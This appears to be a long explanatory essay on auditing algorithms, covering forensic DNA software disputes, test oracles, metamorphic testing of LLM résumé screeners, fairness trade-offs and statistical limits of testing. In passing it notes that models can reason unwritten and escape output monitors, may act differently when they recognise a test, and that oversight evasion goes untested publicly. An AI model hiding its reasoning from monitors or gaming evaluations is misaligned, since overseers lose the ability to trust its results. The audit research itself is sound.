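Researchers are a long way from fully explaining how neural networks work. Anthropic's interpretability team spent years pursuing that goal. In December 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) announced that the team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety within 6 to 18 months. Explaining a model completely has proved difficult, but translating its internal activity into text has gone better. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, but does not consider them reliable enough to be its main defence.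 Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

Lindsey also says the work has become more urgent because newer models can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning. People who monitor only what a model writes may therefore miss more.

Some researchers are much more optimistic about reading networks directly. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay by Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that earlier researchers, Cammarata included, misread the evidence when they concluded that networks are hopelessly tangled. In 2023, a project Cammarata had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of a model's neurons, the small units that make up a network. From preliminary audits of a more recent model, Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that only 2–4% of what the neurons do is not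 yet understood. A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports that short descriptions of neurons can predict when they will fire. A reply, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), praises the work but points out that outsiders cannot tell whether it carries over to the leading labs' unpublished designs.

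If Cammarata is right, an auditor might learn that the ranking model has a neuron for graduation years. That would be a very good reason to suspect age discrimination, but the auditor would still have to run applications through the model to find out how many older applicants it pushes below the cut-off.

### Software that interprets mixed DNA

One kind of forensic software is very hard to audit by reading, even though programmers wrote it by hand. Auditors therefore can't simply read ordinary software and reserve testing for software that learned from data.

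Crime laboratories use probabilistic genotyping software on samples that contain DNA from several people, such as a swab from a gun. Analysts look at a fixed set of places in the DNA. At each place a person has two variants, one from each parent, which show up as peaks on a chart. A sample from one person has at most two peaks at each place, and the analyst can compare them directly with a suspect's. In a mixture, the peaks of different people overlap. When there is very little DNA, some variants do not show up, which is called drop-out, and stray DNA can add others.

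Probabilistic genotyping software deals with this uncertainty by calculating a likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = (probability of these results if the suspect contributed) ÷ (probability of these results if an unrelated person contributed instead)

A ratio of 1,000 means that the results are 1,000 times more probable if the suspect contributed than if they did not. A ratio below 1 is evidence that the suspect did not contribute.

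Here is a simplified example with one place and one contributor. The suspect has variants 12 and 15, but only 12 shows up in the sample. In the population, one variant in ten at this place is a 12. Call the probability of drop-out d. If the suspect contributed, then 15 dropped out and 12 did not, which has probability d × (1 − d). An unrelated person could have produced the same result by having two 12s (probability 0.01), at least one of which showed up, or by having one 12 and something else (probability 0.18) that dropped out. So:

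ratio = d(1 − d) ÷ [0.01 × (1 − d²) + 0.18 × d(1 − d)]

If d is 0.3, the ratio is about 4.5, which is evidence against the suspect. If d is 0.01, the ratio is about 0.84, which is weak evidence in the suspect's favour. The formula is the same in both cases, and an auditor who read it would find no mistake.

Real programs also use the heights of the peaks, allow for several contributors and multiply the ratios from all the places. The laboratory calibrates some of the settings to its own equipment, and the analyst estimates how many people contributed. The answer can't be checked against anything like the tax table. Forensic Magazine's *How Courts Decide When Computer DNA Evidence is Reliable*, an article by the developer of one such program, TrueAllele, gives the ratios that five other programs calculated from the same data from a gun: 1.71 thousand, 2.30 thousand, 111 million, 2.56 trillion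 and 17.2 trillion. All five connected the defendant to the gun, as the developer stresses, but the highest ratio is about ten billion times the lowest.

### The fight over the source code

Cybergenetics, which makes TrueAllele, treats the program's source code as a trade secret. According to The Markup's *Powerful DNA Software Used in Hundreds of Criminal Cases Faces New Scrutiny* (2021), even the scientists who wrote the peer-reviewed studies of TrueAllele had never had access to its code.

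Corey Pickett was charged with murder after a 2017 shooting in Jersey City, and TrueAllele linked his DNA to a revolver and a ski mask. In *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), an appeal court ordered prosecutors to give the defence the source code under a confidentiality order. The court also ordered disclosure of testing records, bug reports, change logs and program requirements, which a conventional software auditor would ask for. It noted that nobody independent had ever checked whether TrueAllele correctly carried out its own method, and it cited a breathalyser whose code was found to have significant errors once outsiders could read it. The Markup reports that a federal judge in Pennsylvania also ordered disclosure a few weeks later.

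Prosecutors asked the New Jersey court to reconsider, arguing that people find faults in these programs by testing them. Forensic Magazine's *Corey Pickett Case Puts New Jersey Courts and TrueAllele Head-to-Head* quotes the company's chief executive, Mark Perlin, making the same point: "Lawyers read, scientists test."

Most courts have sided with Cybergenetics. The website Forensic Legibility Examiner reports that a federal appeals court's April 2026 ruling signals that prosecutors need not disclose source code to use evidence from such programs. The company's press release, *TrueAllele Reliability Upheld in Over 50 Admissibility Challenges* (2026), counts more than 50 wins. A win means that a judge thought the evidence reliable enough for a jury to hear, but it does not measure how often the program is wrong.

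### What reading found, and what testing found

The best evidence for reading the code comes from New York City, whose Forensic Statistical Tool produced DNA evidence in more than 1,300 cases from 2011 to 2017, according to *Adversarial Scrutiny of Evidentiary Statistical Software* (Abebe, Hardt and colleagues, 2022). After a court ordered the city to release the code, defence analysts reran a sample from the city's own validation study and got a different likelihood ratio. They traced the difference to a function that dropped a DNA location from the calculation if the frequencies of the variants there added up to at least 97% in any of four ethnic groups. The city had not mentioned this function in its published validation, and the program did not notify users when it dropped a location.

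Dropping a place has the same effect as setting its ratio to 1. In the sample that the analysts reran, the three dropped places should have contributed 0.53 × 3.13 × 1.33, or about 2.2, so the function made the match look less than half as strong as it should have. The function did not always favour the suspect. Buckleton and colleagues conclude from other researchers' results that it tended to lower the ratios of people who had contributed and raise those of people who had not, though the effect looked small. The New Jersey court was harsher, writing that the review had shown the program to be unreliable.

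The analysts needed both methods here. They found the discrepancy by running the program and explained it by reading the code. Buckleton and colleagues accept that someone reading the code could have found the function without testing, because a comment just above it describes what it does.

The developers of STRmix, TrueAllele's main competitor, argue that this is unusual. They have a stake in the matter, but they also list their own mistakes. They describe 18 faults in released DNA programs, 14 of them in STRmix. Users or developers found all 18 by running the software or repeating its calculations separately, and none by code review. In 2014, for example, a laboratory in Queensland noticed that STRmix gave slightly different ratios for the same person depending on whether it ran a single comparison or a database search. The laboratory had to issue new statements in 23 cases, all with minor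 changes. The developers give the date, the laboratory and the version that fixed the fault, so their account is at least easy to check. The New Jersey court believed that analysts had discovered errors in STRmix after its makers had to reveal the code. STRmix (2021) disputed what the case's supporting briefs said about the program.

One example is EuroForMix, a DNA analysis program whose code anyone can download. On one four-person DNA mixture, it gave a likelihood ratio of about 0.02 for a true contributor, while another program, STRmix, gave about 10²⁰. EuroForMix's developer found and fixed the fault. When the faulty and corrected versions were compared on 13 four-person mixtures, the ratio differed by a factor of more than 1,000 for 9 of 52 true contributors and 718 of 3,198 non-contributors. Buckleton and colleagues, who write DNA software themselves, couldn't see the mistake even when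 shown the exact lines.

This is good evidence that reading code is difficult, but "none found by code review" is weaker evidence against code review than it sounds. Few outsiders have been able to read the code of STRmix or TrueAllele, and those who could often worked under tight restrictions, so code review has had few chances to succeed. Buckleton and colleagues themselves think that defendants should have access to the code and a working copy of the program to test.

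### Five audits that met the standard

If an audit relies mostly on testing, the quality of the tests matters a great deal. Before a laboratory uses a DNA program in real cases, it has to carry out an internal validation study. Its staff prepare mixtures from people whose DNA they know, run the program and count how often it points to the wrong people or misses the right ones. They know who contributed to each mixture, but they still don't know exactly what likelihood ratio the program should report.

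In 2020 the standards board of the American Academy of Forensic Sciences published ASB 018, a standard for validation studies of probabilistic genotyping software, which is used to interpret DNA evidence. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026) treats these studies as audits and compares five of them with the standard. All five concerned STRmix, with two from New York City's laboratory and one each from Colorado, Palm Beach County and Maryland. Three predated ASB 018, and only Maryland's claimed to comply with it. Jin and colleagues found that all five could count as compliant under the most permissive reading of the requirements, but that the studies fell short of the standard's own aims at all five stages examined.

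The standard aims to cover the analyst as well as the software, since the analyst estimates the number of contributors. Palm Beach and Maryland left out that estimate by giving the program the true number, which nobody knows in a real case. When New York let its staff estimate the number, they guessed too low for 25 of 40 five-person samples, and some of those errors led the program to miss real contributors.

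ASB 018 defines validation in terms of "predetermined specifications" but does not require a laboratory to write any down. In Maryland's worst results, the program wrongly pointed to 1.3% of non-contributors (false positives) and missed 16% of contributors (false negatives). The laboratory concluded that it had performed "as expected", which a defence lawyer might dispute.

The laboratories often tested a narrow set of samples. All five measured accuracy only on DNA from one person, the easiest kind, although the standard also considers simple two-person mixtures suitable. Maryland used a single four-person sample to see how much the ratio varied between repeated runs, while New York's later study used eight samples with two to five contributors. None of the laboratories discussed whether it had tested enough.

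None of the five studies used the errors to rule out any type of sample, although that is the main purpose of such a study. New York's earlier report called its false positives "not a failure of STRmix", and Colorado only advised its analysts to be careful in such situations. Federal courts have excluded DNA evidence because a sample fell outside the range that a laboratory had validated, so a missing limit can affect a trial.

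At the last stage, reporting, the laboratories described their samples as "varying" in the amount of DNA or the proportions of the mixture, often without giving the ranges. New York's earlier report charted the ratios for non-contributors but left out the exact values, so outsiders could see that there were false positives but could not check them properly.

Jin and colleagues blame much of this on the wording of the standard, which directs laboratories to "address" accuracy and "consider" the effect of a wrong number of contributors. A laboratory can consider that effect without measuring it. The copyright notices and a covering memo also suggest that STRmix's developers carried out part or all of some studies. If so, those studies were not independent.

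Five reports are a small sample, since around 100 American laboratories have probably done such a study, and they come from a public collection to which laboratories contribute voluntarily. Two of the researchers often testify as experts in cases involving this software, and one of them, Nathaniel Adams, was the defence expert in the Pickett case. But the study's aim is to show what the standard permits, and five examples are enough to do that. Judges do rely on the standard. In *United States v. Anderson*, for example, the court counted compliance with standards, including this board's, in favour of admitting the evidence.

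### Where the line runs

DNA software shows that the label "AI" is a poor guide to how an auditor should work. A more useful guide is whether a person can follow the steps from input to output, and whether anyone can work out the right output independently. For payroll, both are possible. With a ten-line scorecard that a vendor sells as AI, anyone can follow the steps, but nobody can independently work out who the best applicants are. With a DNA program, an expert can follow the steps only with great effort, and nobody knows the right ratio. With a large language model, nobody can yet follow the steps in full, and for many of its tasks people disagree about what a right answer would be.

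The practical difference is therefore whether someone specified the behaviour exactly or it is learned or statistical. When it is learned or statistical, the code is still useful because it can reveal a hidden rule or explain a strange result. But the auditor's conclusion will rest mostly on tests, and someone has to decide what would count as a failure before running them.

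## How an auditor decides whether an output is right

To find a mistake in a program's output, an auditor has to know what the output should have been. Software testers call whatever supplies the right answer a test oracle. For the payroll program, the oracle is the tax authority's table. If the table gives $212 for an employee and the program withholds $221, the program is wrong.

To judge whether an output about a job applicant is right, the employer has only the records of its recruiters' past decisions. Seca (2021) writes in *A Review on Oracle Issues in Machine Learning* that "the oracle is the data", and that the data do not always represent the problem correctly.

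### Past decisions as a reference

Developers usually keep some of the records out of training and then count how often the model's decisions match the recruiters'. This match rate can differ from the model's accuracy because recruiters make mistakes. Suppose the model matches the recruiters for 90 applicants out of 100, and the recruiters misjudged 20 of the 100. If all ten disagreements concern people the recruiters misjudged, the model is right about 90 applicants. If all ten concern people they judged correctly, it is right about only 70. A perfect model would match the recruiters for 80 applicants, so it would score lower on this test than the model in either case.

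The auditor could use later job performance as the reference instead, but the employer knows that only for the people it hired. Economists call this the selective labels problem. *Hiring as Exploration* (2024), a study of résumé-screening algorithms, used a firm's data that included demographics for all applicants but outcomes only for those who got an interview. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019) points out that recruiters also learn things in an interview that no dataset records.

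An auditor who knows that recruiters were biased still has to find out what the model learned to predict, because biased decisions don't always produce a model with the same bias. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2019) describes a case in which a manager hires Black applicants only if they seem much better than the white applicants. The few who are hired will tend to outperform white colleagues with the same qualifications on paper, so a model that learns from job performance will overrate Black applicants. A model that learns from the manager's decisions would instead copy the prejudice.

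### What Zhang and colleagues compare

*Machine Learning Testing* (Zhang, Harman and colleagues, 2019) surveys 144 papers and lists the main differences between testing conventional software and testing machine learning.

Testers of conventional software look for bugs in the code. In machine learning, a bug may be in the data, the training program, or the framework, which is the library of ready-made code that the program relies on. Conventional software can also have faulty data, as when a payroll program uses last year's tax table. But a clerk can check a tax table line by line against the published one, and nobody can check ten years of hiring decisions that way.

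Test inputs also differ. A payroll tester makes up an employee, while someone testing a learning program can make up a whole training set, such as 100 applicants whom imaginary recruiters chose purely for their experience. If training then gives a large weight to having a degree, something is wrong with the program.

Developers of conventional software usually define the expected outputs themselves. For machine learning, people typically confirm the answers by hand, and companies often pay labelling firms to do it. These answers are less reliable, so false alarms are prevalent in machine learning tests and rare in conventional ones, according to Zhang and colleagues.

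It is also unclear when an auditor has tested a model enough. Conventional testers measure coverage, such as the share of the program's lines or branches that their tests run. Davis's six punched cards triggered each of the payroll program's reasons for rejecting a pay change. But scoring a single applicant runs every line of the ranking model's weighted sum, so the auditor reaches 100% coverage after one test and has learned almost nothing. Zhang and colleagues list the adequacy criteria for machine learning as "unknown". Researchers have proposed measuring the share of a network's neurons that the tests activate. According to Marijan and Gotlieb (2022), in *Software Testing for Machine Learning*, a set of tests that activates every neuron is easy to find, and the network may still fail on trivially altered inputs.

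### Comparing two programs

Differential testing is one of several substitutes for an oracle. The tester gives the same inputs to two or more programs that should do the same job and examines the cases where they disagree. For the ranking model, an auditor could train a second model on the same records with a different method, run 1,000 applications through both, and have someone read the 50 whose scores differ most. If the two scores for an application differ enough to matter, at least one of the models must be wrong about it.

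An auditor can compare a program's output with a second program's, but a second program may not exist, and the comparison cannot find mistakes that both programs make. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, discuss experiments in which separate teams wrote the same program, in the hope that their mistakes would differ. Using several versions improved reliability, but much less than it would have if the versions had failed independently. Some inputs are harder than others, so if one version fails on an input, another is more likely to fail on it too.

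Language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* reports that, on one dataset of questions with three wrong options each, two models that both answered incorrectly chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that failed on the same legal question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. In that study, a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer for 98.4% of the questions, but voting did not reliably identify it.

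Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models accept the same false claim. If the models accept false claims at the rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then:

shared errors = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose two models each accept 10% of false claims. If their errors were independent, both would accept 1% of false claims. Gorbett and colleagues measured an average correlation of about 0.25 between models' answers. At that correlation, both would accept 3.25%.

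Gorbett and colleagues found that pairing models from different families did little to reduce shared errors. When they used readings of the models' internal activity, the correlation fell from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of taking the readings, shared errors rose slightly. An auditor who wants a second model as a check would apparently do better to look for an accurate one than for one from a different family.

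### Changing only the name

In metamorphic testing, the auditor changes an input in a way that should have a known effect on the output. For example, the auditor scores an application, changes only the applicant's name, and scores it again. If the two scores differ, the model has failed, and the auditor can tell this without knowing the right score. The rule that the scores should match is called a metamorphic relation. Other relations specify the direction in which the score may change. Adding a relevant qualification, for instance, should never lower it.

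Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, used this idea to create right answers for résumé screening where none existed. They collected 186 job advertisements, listed the required and preferred qualifications in each, and had language models write a résumé for each that met exactly the required qualifications. They then removed one, two or three required qualifications to make a weaker candidate, or added preferred ones to make a stronger one. Regardless of one's views on hiring, a screener should choose the candidate who has all of the other's qualifications and more.

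When the résumés differed by one qualification, Claude Sonnet 4 chose the stronger candidate in 87% to 93% of pairs, depending on which model had written the résumés. GPT-5 did so in 83% to 90%, and Llama 3.3 70B in only 44% to 50%. Most of the models' errors were refusals to choose, which are less harmful than choosing the wrong person if a recruiter then looks at the pair. On real résumés from an internet forum, the models' accuracy was nine percentage points lower on average. All these models are now at least a year old, so current ones may well do better.

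Castleman and colleagues also gave the models equally qualified candidates who differed only in signs of race and sex, so the right response was to decline to choose. When the signs were explicit, such as an award from a professional association for a particular group, the models wrongly preferred white men in 14% of cases and the other groups in 24% on average. An auditor who tested only for bias against women and Black applicants would have missed this.

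A model's output can also depend on how a résumé is written. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, made up 102 candidates for 17 occupations and wrote each one's résumé in five ways, for example as bullet points, as paragraphs or with an AI's polish. An automatic check removed versions that changed the facts. The most accurate of the small open models they tested picked the stronger candidate 78% of the time, but its choice changed in 30% of pairs when only the presentation changed. For other models, that figure was as high as 46%.

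But a model can pass name tests and still be wrong. A model that gave every candidate a score of 0.5 would pass them all. Chen and Xiao also tried a simple keyword-matching method. Only 4% of its decisions changed, but it picked the stronger candidate just 49% of the time, about the same as chance.

Gorbett and colleagues show the same gap with pairs of opposite claims. A model that accepts both "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" must be wrong about one of them. A model that accepts the false claim and rejects the true one is also wrong, but its answers don't contradict each other. After correcting for the models' tendency to say yes, the researchers found that contradictions revealed between 30% and 78% of the errors that pairs of models shared.

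Changing the name can also leave other clues in place. The two-weight ranking model passes the name test automatically, because the name is not one of its inputs. A larger model might ignore names too, but mark down applicants from women's colleges. The auditor would have to think of that relation and test it separately. Somebody also has to decide which relations are correct. Employers can easily agree that a name should not matter, but they may disagree about whether a two-year employment gap should.

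### Human raters and model graders

Another substitute is human judgment. The auditor writes down what makes an applicant suitable and gives a sample of applications to at least two raters who cannot see the model's scores. The auditor then measures how often the raters agree, settles the cases where they disagree, and compares the model's scores with theirs.

Even careful experts disagree about such judgments. In *Measuring what Matters: Construct Validity in Large Language Model Benchmarks*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 specialists classify research papers using shared definitions. For 46 papers that two people classified separately, agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Judging people is presumably harder than classifying papers. Even high agreement might not make the ratings right, because raters can share a prejudice. Castleman and colleagues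 reject human ratings as a reference for this reason, citing Bertrand and Mullainathan's résumé experiment.

People are also slow and expensive, so evaluators increasingly use a language model as the grader. They give it the question, the answer and the marking instructions, and it returns a mark. If the grader makes the same mistake as the model under test, it marks the wrong answer as correct. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that graders overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially ones from the same company. They underrated more accurate models, because a grader that gets a question wrong marks the right answer as incorrect.

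Adding more graders helps less than one might expect. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.391 between the errors of nine model graders. A standard formula for the number of independent votes this is worth gives:

9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

All nine model graders were wrong about the same 51 items out of roughly 1,000. If their errors had been independent, the expected number of such items would have been less than one. An auditor who uses model graders should therefore have people mark a random sample of the same answers and report how often the grader disagreed with them. This approach still requires human judgement, but less of it.

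### When fairness criteria conflict

Even if the auditor knows which applicants are suited to the job, they still need to know what it means to treat two groups equally. It could mean equal precision (the share of selected applicants who are suited), an equal true-positive rate (the share of suited applicants whom the model selects), or an equal false-positive rate (the share of unsuited applicants whom it selects). All three sound reasonable, and a client might well ask for all of them.

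Suppose two groups each have 100 applicants. In group A, 50 are suited to the job, and in group B, 20 are. These shares, 50% and 20%, are the groups' base rates. The model's precision and true-positive rate are both 0.8 in each group.

In group A, it selects 40 of the 50 suited applicants. Those 40 are 80% of its selections, so it selects 50 people in total, ten of them unsuited. Group A has 50 unsuited applicants, so the false-positive rate is 20%.

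In group B, it selects 20 people, of whom 16 are suited and four are unsuited. The group has 20 suited applicants and 80 unsuited ones, so the false-positive rate is four out of 80, or 5%.

An unsuited applicant from group A is thus four times as likely to get an interview as one from group B. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the general equation, in which p is the base rate:

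false-positive rate = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × [(1 − precision) ÷ precision] × true-positive rate

If two groups have different base rates but the same precision and true-positive rate, their false-positive rates must differ, unless the model selects no unsuited applicants. To lower group A's false-positive rate to 5% while still selecting 40 suited people, the model could select only 2.5 unsuited people on average. Its precision would then be 94% in group A and 80% in group B. The model also selects 50% of group A and 20% of group B, so it would do badly on a comparison of selection rates, which New York City's law on hiring tools requires.

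This conflict caused a dispute over COMPAS, software that predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend. ProPublica found that among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been rated high-risk. Northpointe, the company that makes COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating meant the same chance of reoffending for both races. Chouldechova showed that both were right. In the data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so a tool with equal precision for both races had to have unequal error rates.

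An auditor cannot determine which fairness criterion to use by testing more carefully. Under the IEEE standard, whoever initiates an audit supplies the criteria, and the auditor has good reason to insist that they do. If a client asks only whether the model is "fair", the auditor has to choose a criterion, and the choice may determine whether the model passes. The auditor should at least state the choice before running the tests.

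The base rates may be wrong as well. If the employer relied only on its recruiters' past decisions to estimate that 50% of one group and 20% of the other are "suited", part of that gap may come from the recruiters.

### What 300 clean tests support

Suppose an auditor changes the name on 300 applications and the score stays the same every time. This limits how often a name change is likely to affect the score, but it doesn't prove that one never will.

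If the true failure rate is p, the chance that n independent tests all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a failure rate of 1% and 300 tests, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.049. So if the model failed at least 1% of the time, a clean run of 300 would happen less than 5% of the time. Statisticians say that the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 1%. In general:

95% upper bound ≈ 3 ÷ n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. By this rule, 300 tests with no failures support the claim that the failure rate is below 1%, while a claim of below 1 in 10,000 needs about 30,000. If three of the 300 tests fail, the upper bound on the failure rate rises to about 2.6%.

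*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies this rule to eight public sets of prompts used to test whether a model gives harmful answers. The largest has 2,100 prompts, so if a model gives no harmful answers on it, the test supports an upper bound of 0.14% on the model's failure rate for prompts of that kind. That bound would still allow up to 1,400 harmful answers in a million such requests. One popular set has only 313 prompts, and a model that gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 tries would have a 73% chance of completing it without a failure.

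The bound is also weaker for small groups. If only 15 of the 300 applications came from women over 50, the bound for them is roughly 3 ÷ 15, or 20%.

All of this depends on four assumptions stated in *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems: the trials are independent, they come from the conditions in which the system will operate, the auditor can recognise a failure, and the system does not change afterwards.

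Tests are often less independent than they look. If the 300 applications are 30 originals with ten trivial rewordings each, the auditor may have little more than 30 tests, and a bound closer to 10%. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) found that AI developers count different things when they report success rates near zero. An OpenAI figure came from repeated attempts at one task. An Anthropic figure counted tasks, with up to 30 attempts at each. A Google report allowed between five and 30 attempts at each challenge and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded. An auditor can't put these figures directly into the 3/n rule. Some reports give 0% without the number of trials, so the auditor can't apply the rule to them at all.

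The payroll program and the two-weight model give the same answer every time, but a language model usually picks its words partly at random, so the same application may pass in one run and fail in the next. The 3/n rule still works if the auditor runs each of 300 randomly chosen applications once, but the limit then applies to the failure rate averaged over both applicants and runs. That average reveals little about any particular applicant. If the model treats one person unfairly in one run out of ten, a single run will miss it 90% of the time. To find such cases, the auditor has to run the same application repeatedly, and the repeats do not count as new applicants.

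Unrepresentative tests are probably a bigger problem. Suppose 5% of applicants have foreign qualifications and the model misreads half of them, but all the test applications come from people who studied locally. The auditor could run 30,000 tests without a failure and report a failure rate below 1 in 10,000, when the real rate is at least 2.5%. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) notes that existing test cases often do not follow the distribution the system will meet in use. If the auditor knows how the two differ, giving more weight to cases that are underrepresented in the tests can correct for it, but not if a kind of applicant is missing altogether. Auditors sometimes choose unusually hard tests on purpose, which is a good way to find faults, but the resulting failure rate is not an estimate of the rate in use.

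Leaked test data make the bound meaningless, because a model that met the 300 applications and their correct answers in training may pass however badly it does on new ones. Language models learn from much of the public internet, so any published test may leak this way. Castleman and colleagues avoided the problem by generating new résumés from current job advertisements. (A model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is in a test, which is a separate problem.)

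### Whether the test measures the right thing

An auditor may have thousands of independent, representative, unleaked tests and still measure the wrong thing. People often use scores on a benchmark, a standard set of tasks with a scoring rule, as evidence of broad qualities such as reasoning or safety. Psychologists have the same difficulty with tests of intelligence and personality. They say a test has construct validity if its score is evidence of the quality it is meant to measure.

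Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences up to 2024. About 78% defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. About 12% took their tasks only from easily available data, and another 27% did so in part. They give the example of an exam that students sit without a calculator, which uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on it would not predict how well the model handles large numbers. Just over half of the benchmarks came with any evidence of their validity, and only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

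*Measurement Without Validity* (2026) suggests that the problem persists. It cites an analysis that compared about 195,000 benchmark questions with the capabilities listed under the EU's AI Act. Of the relevant questions, 61.6% concerned a tendency to make things up and 31.2% concerned reliable performance. None tested whether a model could evade human oversight or copy itself. Developers and governments test for these abilities privately, so the gap is in the public benchmarks rather than in all testing.

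Researchers are now borrowing psychologists' methods for checking tests. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) examines 56 benchmarks for convergent validity (whether tests of the same quality give similar results) and discriminant validity (whether tests of different qualities give different results). Outsiders can do much more of this checking if they have each model's answer to each question, and *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that developers should have to publish these answers. Such data would also let an auditor see whether the ten failures behind a 90% score all involved the same kind of applicant.

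### Conventional software has these problems too

The contrast with payroll may seem unfair, because payroll tax software is about as easy to test as software gets. *Retromorphic Testing* (2023), a paper on conventional software, says that in many real situations developers have neither a detailed specification nor an automatic way to check outputs. Differential and metamorphic testing both existed before anyone applied them to machine learning.

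Even tax software can lack an oracle. The payroll program needs one table, but a full US tax return depends on nearly 9,000 pages of statutes, regulations and rulings, and it takes an expert to work out one person's correct return. In *Metamorphic Testing and Debugging of Tax Preparation Software*, Tizpaz-Niari, Darian and colleagues (2022) therefore tested a free tax program, OpenTaxSolver, without knowing any correct returns. They worked with tax experts to write 16 metamorphic relations for the 2020 tax year. For example, if two taxpayers differ only in age, the older one should get at least as large a refund. They then checked these relations on tens of thousands of imaginary taxpayers and found that the 2020 version gave a credit for low earners to married people filing separately, who were not eligible, and did not properly check the income limit for couples filing jointly.

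Littlewood and Strigini raise a more serious objection, which concerns the number of tests. Regulators required the critical systems of airliners to fail catastrophically less than once in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini calculated what an observer with no prior knowledge of a program could conclude after it had run for t₀ hours without failing:

chance of running another t hours without failure = t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

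If t equals t₀, this is one half, so a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has an even chance of lasting another 1,000. To have an even chance of a billion hours without failure, the observer would first need to see a billion such hours, or about 114,000 years.

Fixing bugs during testing doesn't solve this problem, because testers find the frequent faults first and each later fix brings less improvement. In one military-style command system, reaching a given average time between failures took about 22 times that long in testing early on, and about 70 times later. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. Good development methods and mathematical proofs add some confidence, but Littlewood and Strigini concluded that even all the evidence together fell far short of showing that a system meets such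 requirements.

*Validation of ultra-high dependability… – 20 years on* (2011) says that the original paper's basic message still held. Faster computers had made much longer simulated tests possible, but this made doubts about whether the test oracle was trustworthy more important. The 2011 paper also corrects readers who thought the original had set a fixed limit on what testing can support, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. The limit depends on the system and on how much testing someone will pay for.

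These objections remove much of the distinction. The 3/n rule applies equally to handwritten code and trained weights. For either, an auditor can show by testing alone that the failure rate is below 1%, but not that it is below one in a billion. Conventional software also often lacks specifications and oracles.

The main remaining difference is how people can settle a disagreement about the right answer. If two accountants disagree about a tax return, they can consult the statute and, if necessary, go to court. A programmer can then write the answer into the code, and a tester can write a test for it. Two recruiters who disagree about which applicant is better may have no such rule to consult. The employer can narrow the disagreement by writing down more requirements, such as a pharmacist's licence. Each added requirement makes that part of the decision more like payroll, where written rules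 determine the answer. But an employer that could write down every requirement would have little need for a model that learns from examples.

Knowing a program's logic also helps an auditor generalise from tested cases to untested ones, which is why Davis needed only six punched cards. With a large learned model, the auditor usually cannot tell which applicants the model treats alike, so the conclusion depends more on how the sample was drawn.

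The hard part of the audit therefore differs between the two examples. Everyone agrees that a flight computer has failed if it crashes the aircraft, but nobody can run enough tests to show that such crashes are rare enough. An auditor can easily run 30,000 applications through the ranking model, but then has to find someone who can say which scores were wrong.

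## What the auditor is allowed to see

An auditor can run 30,000 applications through the ranking model only if someone lets them use it. Software auditors who work for the customer seldom struggle to get access, because a company that orders a payroll program can write an audit clause into the contract. An employer who rents a ranking model over the internet may have no such clause, and journalists and rejected applicants have no contract at all. The long dispute over TrueAllele's source code shows that ordinary software can be just as hard to access when the vendor objects.

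### Seven levels of access

Akula and Garibay (2021), in *Audit and Assurance of AI Algorithms*, divide an auditor's access into seven levels. The scheme appears to come from Koshiyama, Kazim and Treleaven (2022), in *Algorithm Auditing*, who describe the same levels in nearly the same words. A longer version of their work, *Towards algorithm auditing*, had circulated as a draft since early 2021. At each level, the auditor keeps what the previous level offered and gets something more. For the ranking model, the levels would look roughly like this:

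| Level | What the auditor gets | What the auditor can now check |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Process | Documents and completed checklists, but no use of the model | Whether the developer followed its own procedures |
| 2. Model | Scores for made-up applications | Whether a new name changes the score, which inputs matter most, and whether odd inputs break the model |
| 3. Inputs | The real applications behind the training | Whether the model selects groups at different rates, and whether its scores reveal whose applications it learned from |
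| 4. Outcomes | The recruiters' decision on each application | How often the model agrees with the recruiters, whether suited applicants from each group have equal chances, and whether the pattern has shifted over time |
| 5. Parameters | Control over the weights | Whether small changes to the weights reshuffle the ranking, and how easily someone could copy the model |
| 6. Learning objective | The goal that training pursued | How much accuracy the employer would lose by retraining for more equal results |
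| 7. White box | Everything about the model, including its structure | Whether the developer chose a suitable kind of model, and whether its repairs work |

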